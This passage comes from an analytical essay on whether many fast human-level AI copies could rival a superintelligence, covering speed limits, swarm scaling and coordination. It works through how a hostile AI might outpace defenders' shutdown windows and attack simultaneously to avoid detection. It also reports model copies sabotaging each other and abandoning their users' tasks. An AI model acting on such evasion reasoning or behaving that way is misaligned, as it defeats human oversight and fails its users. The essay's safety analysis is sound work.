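Factual claims made up the largest share of what the speakers said, but less than a fifth of the root disagreements were about facts. Better information about today's models may therefore do less to settle the argument than experiments on how AI behaves and forecasts that people can later check. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, which supports the first stage of the method. However, the method also relied on models to identify the root disagreements, and most speakers never had a chance to answer each other.

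One of the pairs was Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Koçak and colleagues found three root disagreements between them. One was whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, which is the warning test. The other two were about defence. They disagreed on whether well-behaved AIs could stop rogue ones, and on whether people can invent countermeasures after a new technology appears, as they usually do, when the first failure may be fatal.

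Substitution did not come up between LeCun and Yampolskiy, and Koçak and colleagues did not design their study to find disagreements about it. They paired optimists with pessimists, so they never compared a pessimist who fears vast numbers of human-level copies with one who fears a mind better than any human's.

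## How much faster thinking achieves

Speed is the easiest of the digital advantages to study separately, because engineers can make a mind faster without making it smarter or adding copies. A copy that thinks 20 times as fast as a person and never sleeps does 480 hours of thinking in a day, as much as an office worker does in twelve weeks. Twenty copies at human speed could do the same amount in a day, but only by dividing the work. If each step depends on the one before, as in a long derivation, the work can't be divided and would take them twenty days.

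### How fast models work in 2026

The simplest measure of thinking speed is how fast a model writes. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* listed Mercury 2 as the fastest model, at 939 tokens a second, with the runner-up at 436. Neither was among the most capable models in the comparison. Harris (2026) reports in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that Astra, a leading model, now has a mode that generates tokens up to eight times as fast as its standard one.

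Epoch AI assumed that a person thinks at 380 words a minute, or about 8 tokens a second. A model that writes 50 tokens a second is six times as fast as that, and Mercury 2 is over a hundred times as fast. But models often need more tokens than a person for the same job. GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens on programming tasks that take a person an hour. At 50 tokens a second, writing that many would take between 33 minutes and five and a half hours, so the model might well finish after the person. At 400 tokens a second, it would take between 4 and 42 minutes.

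Finishing times for whole tasks are more informative, but few sources give them for both models and people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, the test of operating a computer, compared with 75 minutes for an earlier model. It gives no human time. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that a specialist has usually needed weeks or months to design a protein that binds to a chosen target. Claude models succeeded on 14 of 15 targets, but the paper doesn't report how long they took.

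Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, reports that two research systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, took hours to do literature review, hypothesis refinement and data interpretation that would typically take a team weeks or months. Some of that speedup probably comes from parallel work, since Co-Scientist consists of several agents. The speedup also applies only to the reading and thinking parts of research.

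### Amdahl's law for a faster mind

Amdahl's law, which limits what extra processors can do, also limits what a faster mind can do. Let *f* be the share of a job's original duration that speeds up, and *s* the factor by which it speeds up. Then

overall speed-up = 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose a project takes a person 100 days, half of them spent thinking and half waiting for experiments, deliveries and other people. A mind 100 times as fast does the thinking in half a day but still waits 50 days, so it finishes about twice as fast. If thinking took 90 of the 100 days, the fast mind would need 0.9 days to think and would spend 10 waiting, so it would finish about nine times as fast.

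| Share of the job that speeds up | Thinking 20 times as fast | 100 times as fast | 10,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 50.3 | 99.0 |

Beyond a certain point, faster thinking adds almost nothing unless nearly the whole job is thinking. MIRI's imaginary nation of scientists does two hundred years of thinking a week. If a tenth of their research consisted of experiments that ran at the usual pace, they would complete only ten weeks' worth of research each week.

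However, *f* is not fixed. A mind 100 times as fast as ours has almost two years to think during a one-week experiment, and it can use that time to choose the next experiment well. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) treats this choice as the main problem for scientific agents and recommends weighing an idea's plausibility and cost against how much a result would reduce uncertainty. If better choices halved the experiments in the second project, the project would take 5.9 days and the speed-up would rise from nine to seventeen. Thinking can therefore replace some of the waiting, but only where existing knowledge is good enough to show which experiments are unnecessary.

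### Software

Software should be a favourable case for AI, since nearly all the work happens on computers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The three generations of tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three.

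| Stage of the work | Output as a multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

In an interview with MIT Sloan, Demirer said that developers report doing in minutes what used to take a day. Yet they release only 30% more software. Amdahl's law would give the same 30% increase if writing code became 17.3 times as fast but made up only a quarter of the work behind a release. The comparison is rough because some of the extra lines of code may be padding.

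Demirer and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the people who review and launch the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. If the two had equal weight at some stage, even an unlimited supply of code would raise that stage's output by only 26%. They also found that the number of new apps rose overall across four marketplaces, but the total use of those apps in their first three months did not. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

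One company's records show what can happen when people try to remove such a bottleneck. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they adopted AI, and used colleagues whose AI use had not changed to account for other trends.

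The firm reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3. The main estimate of each developer's gain from using AI is smaller, at 1.46-fold. The exact gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

Total pull requests more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as much to check. As a result, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, which is some evidence that quality held, though He and colleagues note that this measure misses many defects.

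Narayanan and Kapoor rely on slow human steps to keep capability from turning quickly into power. The firm's experience suggests that such steps may not last, because they hold up more work as the steps around them speed up. Code review is also one of the places where a person might notice that an AI had done something harmful. The firm gave up part of that check within a year, for ordinary business reasons and with no AI pushing for it.

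### Science

Scientists have a bottleneck that is harder to remove. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models, and a survey of scientists. The scientists said AI saved them almost seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research.

Hall says in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the survey covered 637 people from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as physical experiments or data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output.

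These are scientists' own impressions, but a longer backlog is what we would expect if thinking became faster and testing did not. It is not necessarily a bad sign, since the new backlog could include better ideas. Codreanu told Hall that the effect differs by field. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but someone has to make a protein and test it in a living system. Automated laboratories could help, but the Stanford data scientist James Zou said that they mostly handle some kinds of chemistry and that animal experiments are much harder to automate.

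Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) includes scenarios, not forecasts, for how much research could accelerate. According to the summary in *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), research output in statistics and computer science would about double with AI's current abilities, and would rise at most 15- or 16-fold if AI did everything except physical work. By Amdahl's law, a 16-fold ceiling would mean that about 6% of the work still went at its old pace. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) adds that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry.

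People also slow AI down, less visibly, when they supervise it. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that, on average, they followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests. A model that answers in a second gains little from its speed if it then waits an hour for someone to read the answer. A hostile AI acting on its own would not have this delay, so studies of AI as an assistant may underestimate how much speed would help such an AI.

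### Contests against a slower opponent

Thinking faster does not make a cell culture grow faster. But when an opponent is trying to stop a plan, how long the plan takes matters less than whether it succeeds before the opponent can respond.

Suppose two sides take turns to observe, decide and act, and a decision takes a person an hour. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast decides in 36 seconds. If every action takes an hour, because a lorry has to arrive somewhere, the AI makes about two moves for each of its opponent's. If every action takes a second, because it is a command to a computer or an order on a stock exchange, the AI makes about 97. Faster thinking should therefore give a larger advantage in a struggle over computers or money, where actions are quick, than in one over factories, where they are slow. Persuasion lies somewhere in between, because an AI can compose its argument quickly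 but its target still has to read it.

Thinking faster doesn't help with planning that an attacker can do in advance, though. Human conspirators can plan for months in secret and act in an afternoon. For example, an attack might need 720 hours of thinking and 10 hours of action, against defenders who can shut everything down 24 hours after the first visible move. If all the thinking can be done beforehand, people could carry out the attack as well as an AI could. If the thinking depends on how the defenders react, it has to happen after the first move, and people would need 730 hours and fail. An AI that thinks 20 times as fast would need 46 hours and also fail. At 100 times human speed, it would need about 17 hours and succeed, even though it would spend more than half of that time waiting for its actions to finish.

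Defenders can respond by slowing the contest. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and a bank can hold a large transfer until the next day. Luuk's simulation suggests that such delays can work if the AI cannot bypass them. They are harder to impose on cyberattacks, because useful systems have to respond immediately. Delays also slow down honest users, so there will be pressure to shorten them, as there was at the software firm.

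### Whether speed alone creates a new danger

A human-level mind that ran fast enough could be a new kind of danger compared with human opponents. Emergency committees, police forces and courts all assume that adversaries need time to think. More human adversaries wouldn't pose the same problem in a contest where each decision depends on the last, because a larger group can't make those decisions any faster. But human-level AI would pose this danger as soon as someone ran it fast enough, so the danger can't make superintelligence a different kind of threat. If anything, it supports Karnofsky's view that human-level AI would be dangerous enough.

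Speed might come to resemble better thinking in one way. A copy running at 100 times human speed could do a century of thinking about one problem in a year, and no person has ever worked on a problem for that long. People do continue each other's work, but whoever takes over has to learn it first, and loses whatever the predecessor never wrote down. A fast copy might therefore reach results that no person has reached, even if a person could have taken each step. To do so, it would have to remember what it worked out in the first decades, and GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory.

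An experiment could show whether speed matters by itself. Astra's fast mode is already up to eight times as fast as its standard mode, and adding pauses to the standard mode could widen the gap to eightyfold. Researchers would first check that the model is equally capable at each speed when it has no time limit. They would then pit one copy against a team of human defenders in a simulated contest, such as a fight for control of a company's accounts, and record how often it wins at each speed. The defenders would use the same tools and procedures throughout.

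The most important comparison is between the fast copy and a group of slow copies that together produce as many tokens an hour. If the slow group wins just as often, speed is only another way to get more thinking. If the fast copy wins contests that the slow group loses, and adding more slow copies doesn't close the gap, speed poses a danger that extra copies don't. Defenders could also learn how quickly they need to respond from the speed at which the AI starts to win.

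## Whether more copies can replace better thinking

Extra copies can do more than divide a job between them. They can also attempt the whole job separately, and then only one of them has to succeed. If each copy succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* copies succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each copy has a 1% chance of succeeding (*p* = 1%), the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with a hundred copies and 95% with three hundred. If *p* = 0, adding copies doesn't help. The last column of the table uses Karnofsky's population of 320 million.

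| Chance that one copy succeeds | 100 copies | 10,000 copies | 1 million copies | 320 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 27% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On these figures, Karnofsky's population would almost certainly manage any task that a single copy could do once in ten million attempts. A superintelligence would differ in kind under the substitution test only if it could reliably do things that human-level copies do less often than that, or never. Genewein and colleagues think such tasks exist for today's models. They expect growth in computing power to unlock abilities that no current model or group of agents has, even on a very large budget.

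Testing can't easily distinguish a tiny chance from none. If a developer lets a model attempt a dangerous task a thousand times and it always fails, the developer can be 95% confident only that the chance of success per attempt is below about 0.3%. The true chance might be one in 100,000, in which case at least one of a million copies would almost certainly succeed.

### Shared errors and unrecognised answers

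Copies of one model tend to miss the same things because they learned from the same data, so their attempts are not independent. Suppose a model solves 1% of the problems in a test when it tries each one once. It might have a 1% chance at every problem, or it might always solve the same 1% and never the others. If a hundred copies tried every problem, at least one copy would solve about 63% of the problems in the first case, but still only 1% in the second. Real models probably fall somewhere in between. Developers can add variety by giving the copies different instructions or by mixing models from different companies, but this helps only if it removes the blind spots that matter for the task.

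Someone also has to recognise the right answer. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also lets through 5% of the wrong ones. If 1% of the copies are right, only about 17% of the accepted answers will be correct, whether there are a hundred copies or a million. A vote could be worse, because if 5% of the copies make the same mistake, that wrong answer gets five times as many votes as the right one.

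A reliable checker makes copies far more useful, especially on problems with several steps. Suppose a solution needs ten separate ideas, and a copy has a 1% chance of finding each one. A single copy has a one in 10²⁰ chance of finding all ten, so even 320 million copies working separately would almost certainly fail. But if the checker can confirm each idea as soon as one copy finds it, and the others can then start from there, seven hundred copies have a 99% chance of completing all ten steps. The copies are no cleverer than before, but no single copy has to find all ten ideas.

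### What teams of agents gain

Teams of agents usually divide a problem, share results and check each other's work, and researchers have begun to measure how much this helps. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) concludes that adding agents mainly increases speed. Larger teams finish many problems sooner, but on harder problems each added agent helps much less than the one before, and eventually more agents may not help at all. He argues that studies predicting an intelligence explosion assume much larger gains from parallel work than experiments have found.

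Naam extends each curve to a billion agents, measuring gains in units of the gain from one agent to ten. Over that range, the result depends more on the curve's shape than on anything measured at the start. The total gain is nine units if every tenfold increase adds the same amount, just under two if each adds half as much as the one before, and about 14,600 if performance grows with the square root of the number of agents. Naam admits there is less experimental data than he would like. He also makes predictions about newly released data from Anthropic, which he treats as a natural experiment, and says what would change his mind.

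The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated one of these curves. In his essay *Swarm Scaling*, which Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 475*, he treats a swarm of agents as a new way to use more computing power on an answer. A swarm of four needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to do equally well. Each of the four therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, and because they ran at the same time, the swarm could in theory finish in about half the time.

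Ord summarises the loss with a number λ, which economists use to describe how much researchers get in each other's way. A swarm of *k* agents does as well as one agent with *k*^λ times each member's tokens. If four agents do as well as one agent with twice the tokens, λ is a half. Ord's overall estimate is that using ten times as many agents helps as much as using three to five times as many tokens. A hundredfold increase in agents would then be equivalent to a 9- to 25-fold increase in tokens, less than the thirtyfold gain that MacAskill and Moorhouse assume for a hundredfold increase in researchers. A million agents would do as well as one agent with between about 700 and 16,000 times the tokens, if the pattern held that far.

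Those are large gains, and Ord had hoped they would be smaller, because he thinks a lower λ would make an intelligence explosion less likely. Ord and Naam can both be right about the value of more copies, because Ord is counting equivalent tokens and Naam is counting progress on harder problems. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord argues that steady gains in ability have required exponentially more computing power. Suppose every tenfold increase in tokens raises a model's ability by one step. With λ at a half, a million agents are worth a thousand times one agent's tokens, which is a large gain by Ord's measure but only three steps by Naam's. Whether three steps matter depends on what they allow the swarm to do.

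### When a team does worse than one agent

More agents can also make the result worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team: independent agents, agents under a central coordinator, agents that deal directly with each other, and a hybrid. It tests 260 configurations on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the same tools, instructions and computing power throughout. Better models improved average performance under every arrangement. Teams improved performance only when their way of coordinating suited the structure of the task, and otherwise reduced it.

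Huxiu's *GraphWorkflow 提速 62.5% 后，Agent 蜂群真正要解决的是组织问题* (2026) gives figures that appear to come from the same research. On some tasks a team did 80.8% better than a single agent, and on others 70% worse. Adding agents was much less likely to help once a single agent succeeded about 45% of the time. Teams of independent agents amplified errors up to 17.2 times, compared with about 4.4 times for teams with central checking. We would expect this difference if recognising mistakes is a large part of the problem.

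The comparison is strict, however, because a team had to share the same amount of computing power that a single agent had to itself. The substitution test allows human-level copies to use more hardware than a superintelligence, within realistic limits, and a team that loses with equal computing power might still win with a hundred times as much. The losses do show that coordination has drawbacks, which can outweigh the benefits of working as a team.

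Adding agents can start to reduce efficiency while a team is still small. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built web applications. Each member needed fewer tokens as a team grew to about eight, but more as it grew beyond that, because coordination took up a growing share of the work. If the agents write at the same pace, the larger teams are slower as well as more expensive. The title refers to Fred Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month*, a 1975 book on software projects whose best-known rule is that adding people to a late project makes it later.

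Eight is far below the numbers in this debate, but it applies to one kind of task and one way of organising the agents. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, organises its swarms differently, with some agents only planning and others only carrying out narrow pieces of work. A single agent on a long job tends either to get absorbed in details and forget the wider aim, or to remember the aim and do the details badly. Cursor suspects that swarms do well more because each agent has less to keep in mind than because the agents work in parallel. If so, copies can replace one part of better thinking by making up for an individual model's limited ability to keep track of a large problem, although a model that could keep track of the whole problem would not need copies for this.

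Other limits come from the problem itself. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates a search for a better way to train an AI model. The search has about 723 steps in 17 layers. Each step modifies an earlier one, so an agent can start it only when the steps it builds on are complete. Early steps take one unit of time and the deepest take ten. With these settings, one agent would need about 3,000 units to complete every step, but the longest chain takes about 94 units however many agents there are. An unlimited swarm could therefore finish only about 32 times as fast as one agent, which is the kind of limit Amdahl's law describes.

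Chai fitted the simulation to two real searches, one for a language model and one for an image generator. In both, the best result lay more than nine tenths of the way down. Most of the steps are much higher up, so a swarm can complete much of the search well before it finds the best recipe. Improvements also become rarer with depth, falling in the simulation from about five in six changes near the start to about one in three at the bottom.

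Running separate searches can help in a way that adding more workers to one search cannot, because some of the searches may start in more promising directions. About one simulated search in six contains a recipe that scores at least 0.95 out of 1. By the repeated-attempts formula, ten searches would have an 84% chance of containing at least one such recipe. Ten searches need ten times the hardware but no extra time, and the developer can identify the best recipe fairly easily by measuring how well each one performs.

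### Fifty thousand people against Kasparov

In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against a World team that anyone could join. Each side had a day for each move. A few strong young players recommended moves for the World team, members analysed the position on a public forum, and the team played the move with the most votes. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

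The case supports both sides of the argument. Almost every member of the team would have lost to Kasparov quickly, so the group played far better than its typical member. Yet even with tens of thousands of players, the team lost to one exceptional player, partly because good chess moves are hard to recognise. When the strongest analysts found one, they still had to persuade a majority of people who understood the position less well.

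This single game supports few conclusions about AI. Kasparov moved first and could read the forum where his opponents discussed their plans. The World's members had jobs and came and went, while copies of an AI could work on the position all day and let the best analyst decide. A better organised group might have drawn or won. Much of the World's analysis also came from its strongest players, so the result is better evidence about whether a few good players can match a great one than about whether 50,000 average players can.

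Modern chess programs are a harder case, because they play far better than any human champion. A team of grandmasters without computers would have no realistic chance against one in an ordinary game. With enough time they could in principle do the program's calculations by hand, but the limits on time and hardware are meant to exclude that kind of substitution. Human-level copies would face fewer limits than the grandmasters. They could write a chess program in an afternoon and use it, so a gap in individual skill matters less when the weaker minds can build tools that close it.

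### The Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes

Mathematics should suit large numbers of copies unusually well, because a computer can check a proof if it is written precisely enough. The most famous result of 2026 is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that a certain function, closely connected with the prime numbers, equals zero only at points on a single line, apart from some easily described exceptions.

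On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments, and is probably longer than all the Lean code people had previously written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day with several checking programs. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines long and covers the generalised hypothesis, which extends Riemann's claim to a wider family of functions.

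Alpöge also tried to produce a version that people could read. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that this version grew to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". At fifty pages a day, a mathematician would need almost fourteen years to read it.

One copy writing 50 tokens a second, at ten tokens a line, could type out the proof's 17.4 million lines in about 40 days, so the length alone doesn't show that many copies were needed. Finding the proof presumably took far more work, and the important question is how much of that work went into failed attempts. A correct proof could have come from a great many copies making progress in small steps, with Lean confirming each intermediate result, as in the example of the ten ideas. It could also have come from the model finding a route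 that no mathematician would have found, then needing 17 million lines to fill in the details.

The long history of failure also doesn't show that human-level copies couldn't have solved the problem. Mathematicians had tried for 167 years, but there were probably never tens of thousands of them working on it full-time for a decade, which is DeepMind's standard for superintelligence. They also had no reliable way to combine thousands of partial results.

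OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, gives a better idea of the numbers. The company announced its solution in September 2026. Genewein and colleagues describe it as a proof that a fluid under an outside force can "blow up", meaning its motion becomes infinitely violent in a finite time. Noah Smith, introducing Naam's article on his blog, notes that many people attribute the solution to a large swarm. The VentureBeat report he links to puts the swarm at 10,000 agents and adds that OpenAI could not rule out having benefited from a researcher's private data.

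Ord estimates that running 10,000 agents is worth about as much as giving one agent 80 to 625 times as many tokens. A single copy working at the same pace would have needed about a year and a half to twelve years for each week the swarm spent on the problem. If so, the swarm mostly shortened a very long project. That still matters for the substitution test, because a result that takes twelve years may be no use in a conflict. However, the estimate comes from much smaller swarms, and a single copy might lose track of the problem long before twelve years had passed.

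Cost may not limit such efforts for long. Williams's newsletter reported that OpenAI spent millions on the problem. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, computing that cost $1 million in 2026 would cost about $250 six years later. Many groups could then afford a swarm that only the largest companies can run today.

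Neither result separates the effect of more copies from the effect of better ones, because the models were already far above the human level in mathematics. To separate them, researchers could give the same problem to a strong model and to an older one whose mathematics is closer to a capable person's, and run ten, a hundred and a thousand times as many copies of the older model. Both would use Lean, and neither could have the finished proof in its training data. If the older model eventually succeeded, more copies would have replaced better thinking. If its progress levelled off at the same point however many copies it had, the stronger model would have an ability that more copies could not supply. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* found a consistent benefit from better models but a mixed one from teams. This suggests that the older model would need a great many copies, but it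 does not show whether any number would be enough.

Smith doubts that the distinction matters much in practice, because the models keep improving anyway. That is reasonable for forecasting what AI will do next year. The distinction matters more to someone deciding whether to stop AI development at the human level, who needs to know what developers could still achieve by adding copies of a model they already have.

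### Whether a proof needs new concepts

If DeepMind's abstraction barrier exists, adding more copies could not overcome it. Models that learned only human concepts would have no chance of forming a fundamentally new one, so *p* would be zero for every copy on any problem that required one. The 2026 results are some of the best evidence on whether the barrier exists, but they are not decisive, because a proof can be new without containing a new concept. Mathematicians often solve old problems by combining known ideas in new ways.

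Nobody can yet say which kind of proof Claude produced for the Riemann hypothesis. Romero remarks that we now know the hypothesis is true but not how or why. An earlier AI result is easier to study. Aaronson mentions that, before the full proof, AI had shown that the zeros lie at most 3/8 away from Riemann's line, a weaker version of the kind known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts unpacked this argument, unlike those of other recent AI proofs, and that one mathematician described the implications as "staggering". Experts who can follow a proof can also judge whether its ideas are new or a surprising use of old ones.

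Some AI proofs are elegant. Jared Lichtman, who spent four years proving a conjecture of Paul Erdős, said that GPT-5.4 Pro's solution to another Erdős problem was from "The Book", the imaginary book in which Erdős believed God kept the most elegant proofs. An elegant argument that specialists had not found is better evidence of good thinking than a proof's length is. But it is weaker evidence against the barrier, because elegance often comes from applying a familiar idea in an unexpected place.

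Lean allows a more direct test because authors must define each concept before using it. Researchers could list the definitions in the Riemann proof that don't correspond to anything in existing mathematics, then replace each one with its full meaning wherever it occurs and measure how much longer the proof becomes. Most definitions would save very little. One that saved millions of lines would be a strong candidate for a new concept, and mathematicians could concentrate on understanding it instead of reading the whole proof. Finding no such definition wouldn't show that the barrier is real, because proving the hypothesis may not require a new concept.

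Even if some problems require better thinking and can't be solved by adding more copies, that would not limit the danger very much unless dangerous tasks were among them. Physics may eventually need another idea as original as relativity, but it is much less clear that stealing money, breaking into computers or designing a pathogen requires one.

### Attempts that warn the opponent

The more important difference between mathematics and a struggle for power may be that copies can try again after a wrong proof, losing only some computing time, while a failed bid for power may leave no chance to retry. Ord points out that recent training methods have also improved models mainly at tasks whose answers a computer can check, so their success in mathematics may make them seem better at other tasks than they are.

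Hacking resembles mathematics in both respects, at least in the early stages. An AI can search a copy of a program for flaws, test each one privately and keep those that work. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs for them. Each flaw would let someone with limited access to a computer gain more. Many human-level copies should be able to do the same kind of work, because it requires only some chance of finding each flaw and a reliable way to test it.

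Whether more copies help an AI persuade people depends on whom it needs to persuade. If it needs one gullible helper, it can write to a million people, and a success rate of one in 100,000 is enough. If it needs to persuade one particular guard, the millionth message will not have the same chance of working as the first. Strategy is usually harder to test than persuasion, since a plan for dealing with a government may look good to every copy and still be wrong.

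Failures hurt an AI's chances more if they alert the defenders. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure has a 1% chance of leading the defenders to shut the AI down. If copies try one after another, their chance of succeeding before a shutdown is only about 50%, however many are waiting. An AI that succeeds in 90% of attempts would win about 99.9% of the time. Better thinking helps here in a way that adding copies to the queue cannot, because it avoids failures that could expose the attack. The copies could get around this by all attacking at once, before anyone had time to react. Three hundred of them would then have a 95% chance of success, provided that all took part and none alerted the defenders first.

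## Whether copies would act together

Three hundred simultaneous attacks require three hundred attackers that will all carry out their part. Karnofsky assumes that the 320 million copies he describes would act together in this way, and they are a single threat only if he is right. People with a common interest often fail to act on it, and copies might too, though not always for the same reasons.

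### Free riding

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why people are more tempted to free ride in large groups. Much of what a group wants is a public good, which members enjoy whether or not they helped pay for it. Suppose a $10 contribution produces $100 of benefit, spread evenly over the group. The contributor gets back $20 in a group of five, but only ten cents in a group of a thousand. If all thousand paid, each would spend $10 and receive $100, but none has a selfish reason to pay.

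Small groups therefore often have an advantage over large ones. In Sotala's example, a big company lobbies for a law that helps its whole industry because its own share of the benefit covers the cost, while smaller firms contribute nothing. Large groups do produce some public goods, usually with the help of taxes or other penalties for people who don't contribute, but conspirators would find these harder to impose.

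A successful revolt by AIs would be a public good for the AIs. A copy that took no part would benefit as much as the copies that fought. If the revolt failed, people would presumably delete the fighters first. Selfish copies would therefore each have a reason to wait for others to start, which would give people some protection.

This protection disappears if each copy values a benefit to the others as much as a benefit to itself. Each copy then compares the whole $100 with the $10 cost, regardless of the group's size. In the group of a thousand, a copy would contribute even if it valued a dollar for another copy only as much as ten cents for itself.

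### Superorganisms

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explains how competition might produce uploads as selfless as the minds Sotala described, even if nobody set out to build them. Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related uploads who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

An owner could save an upload when it was rested and alert, run a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output severalfold, but only uploads that accepted deletion would cooperate. If copying had already pushed wages down to the cost of hardware, even a modest productivity advantage would let these uploads outbid the others for computers, and the others could no longer afford to run.

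War would favour superorganisms as well. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other in a first strike but certain to lose 90% of its own inhabitants in the retaliation. Self-interested inhabitants would face a 90% chance of death if their side attacked. A superorganism could restore its lost members from stored files once it had new hardware, so retaliation that would deter people might not deter it.

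*Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, a talk Shulman gave the same year, applies the idea to intelligent software in general. A designed AI might reach the same point more easily than an upload, because it doesn't have to start with a human's fear of death. But today's models learn from human writing, which is full of characters who want to survive, so developers can't assume these models will lack self-interest.

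### Identical software, different aims

Two copies can have identically worded goals and still be rivals. Copies that aim to keep a factory running share an aim, but if the goal is "keep me running", each copy means itself by "me", and the two will compete when only one server is free.

Shulman suggests a partial solution. An upload that cares equally about two future copies of itself has a reason to make them care about each other, since a fight between them would harm something it values. This works only if the original can influence the copies before they exist, so it wouldn't help with copies that a company starts by the million from a stored file.

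Instructions can divide copies too. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of one model were each told to translate the same program into a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended with one copy forcing out the others or with no settlement.

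The newer Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. In several of these, the copies held a contest between the languages, and the losers abandoned the task their user had set. This was a sensible way to end a pointless fight, but it means that copies with conflicting orders can agree among themselves which orders to drop.

Experience can also divide copies that start out identical, because they may develop different values as they do different work. Shulman proposes deleting each copy after a limited time and replacing it from the saved file. A superorganism could staff a whole police force this way without the force's loyalties drifting. But whatever a copy has learned is lost when it is deleted, unless it can pass this on first.

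### Pooling what copies learn

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that digital minds can pass on what they learn far better than people can. He explains that knowledge in a brain depends on the peculiarities of that brain, so a student can acquire it only by slowly learning to imitate what the teacher says and does. But thousands of copies of one model can each study different data and then combine the results directly.

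They do this by averaging changes to their weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. Each copy works out how to adjust every weight to do better on its own data. With *n* copies, the update to each weight is

shared change = (change₁ + change₂ + … + changeₙ)/*n*

If one copy would raise a weight by 0.04 and another would lower it by 0.02, both apply the average and raise it by 0.01. Every copy then gets some of the benefit of data it never saw. The abstract of Hinton's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol calls digital minds "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information".

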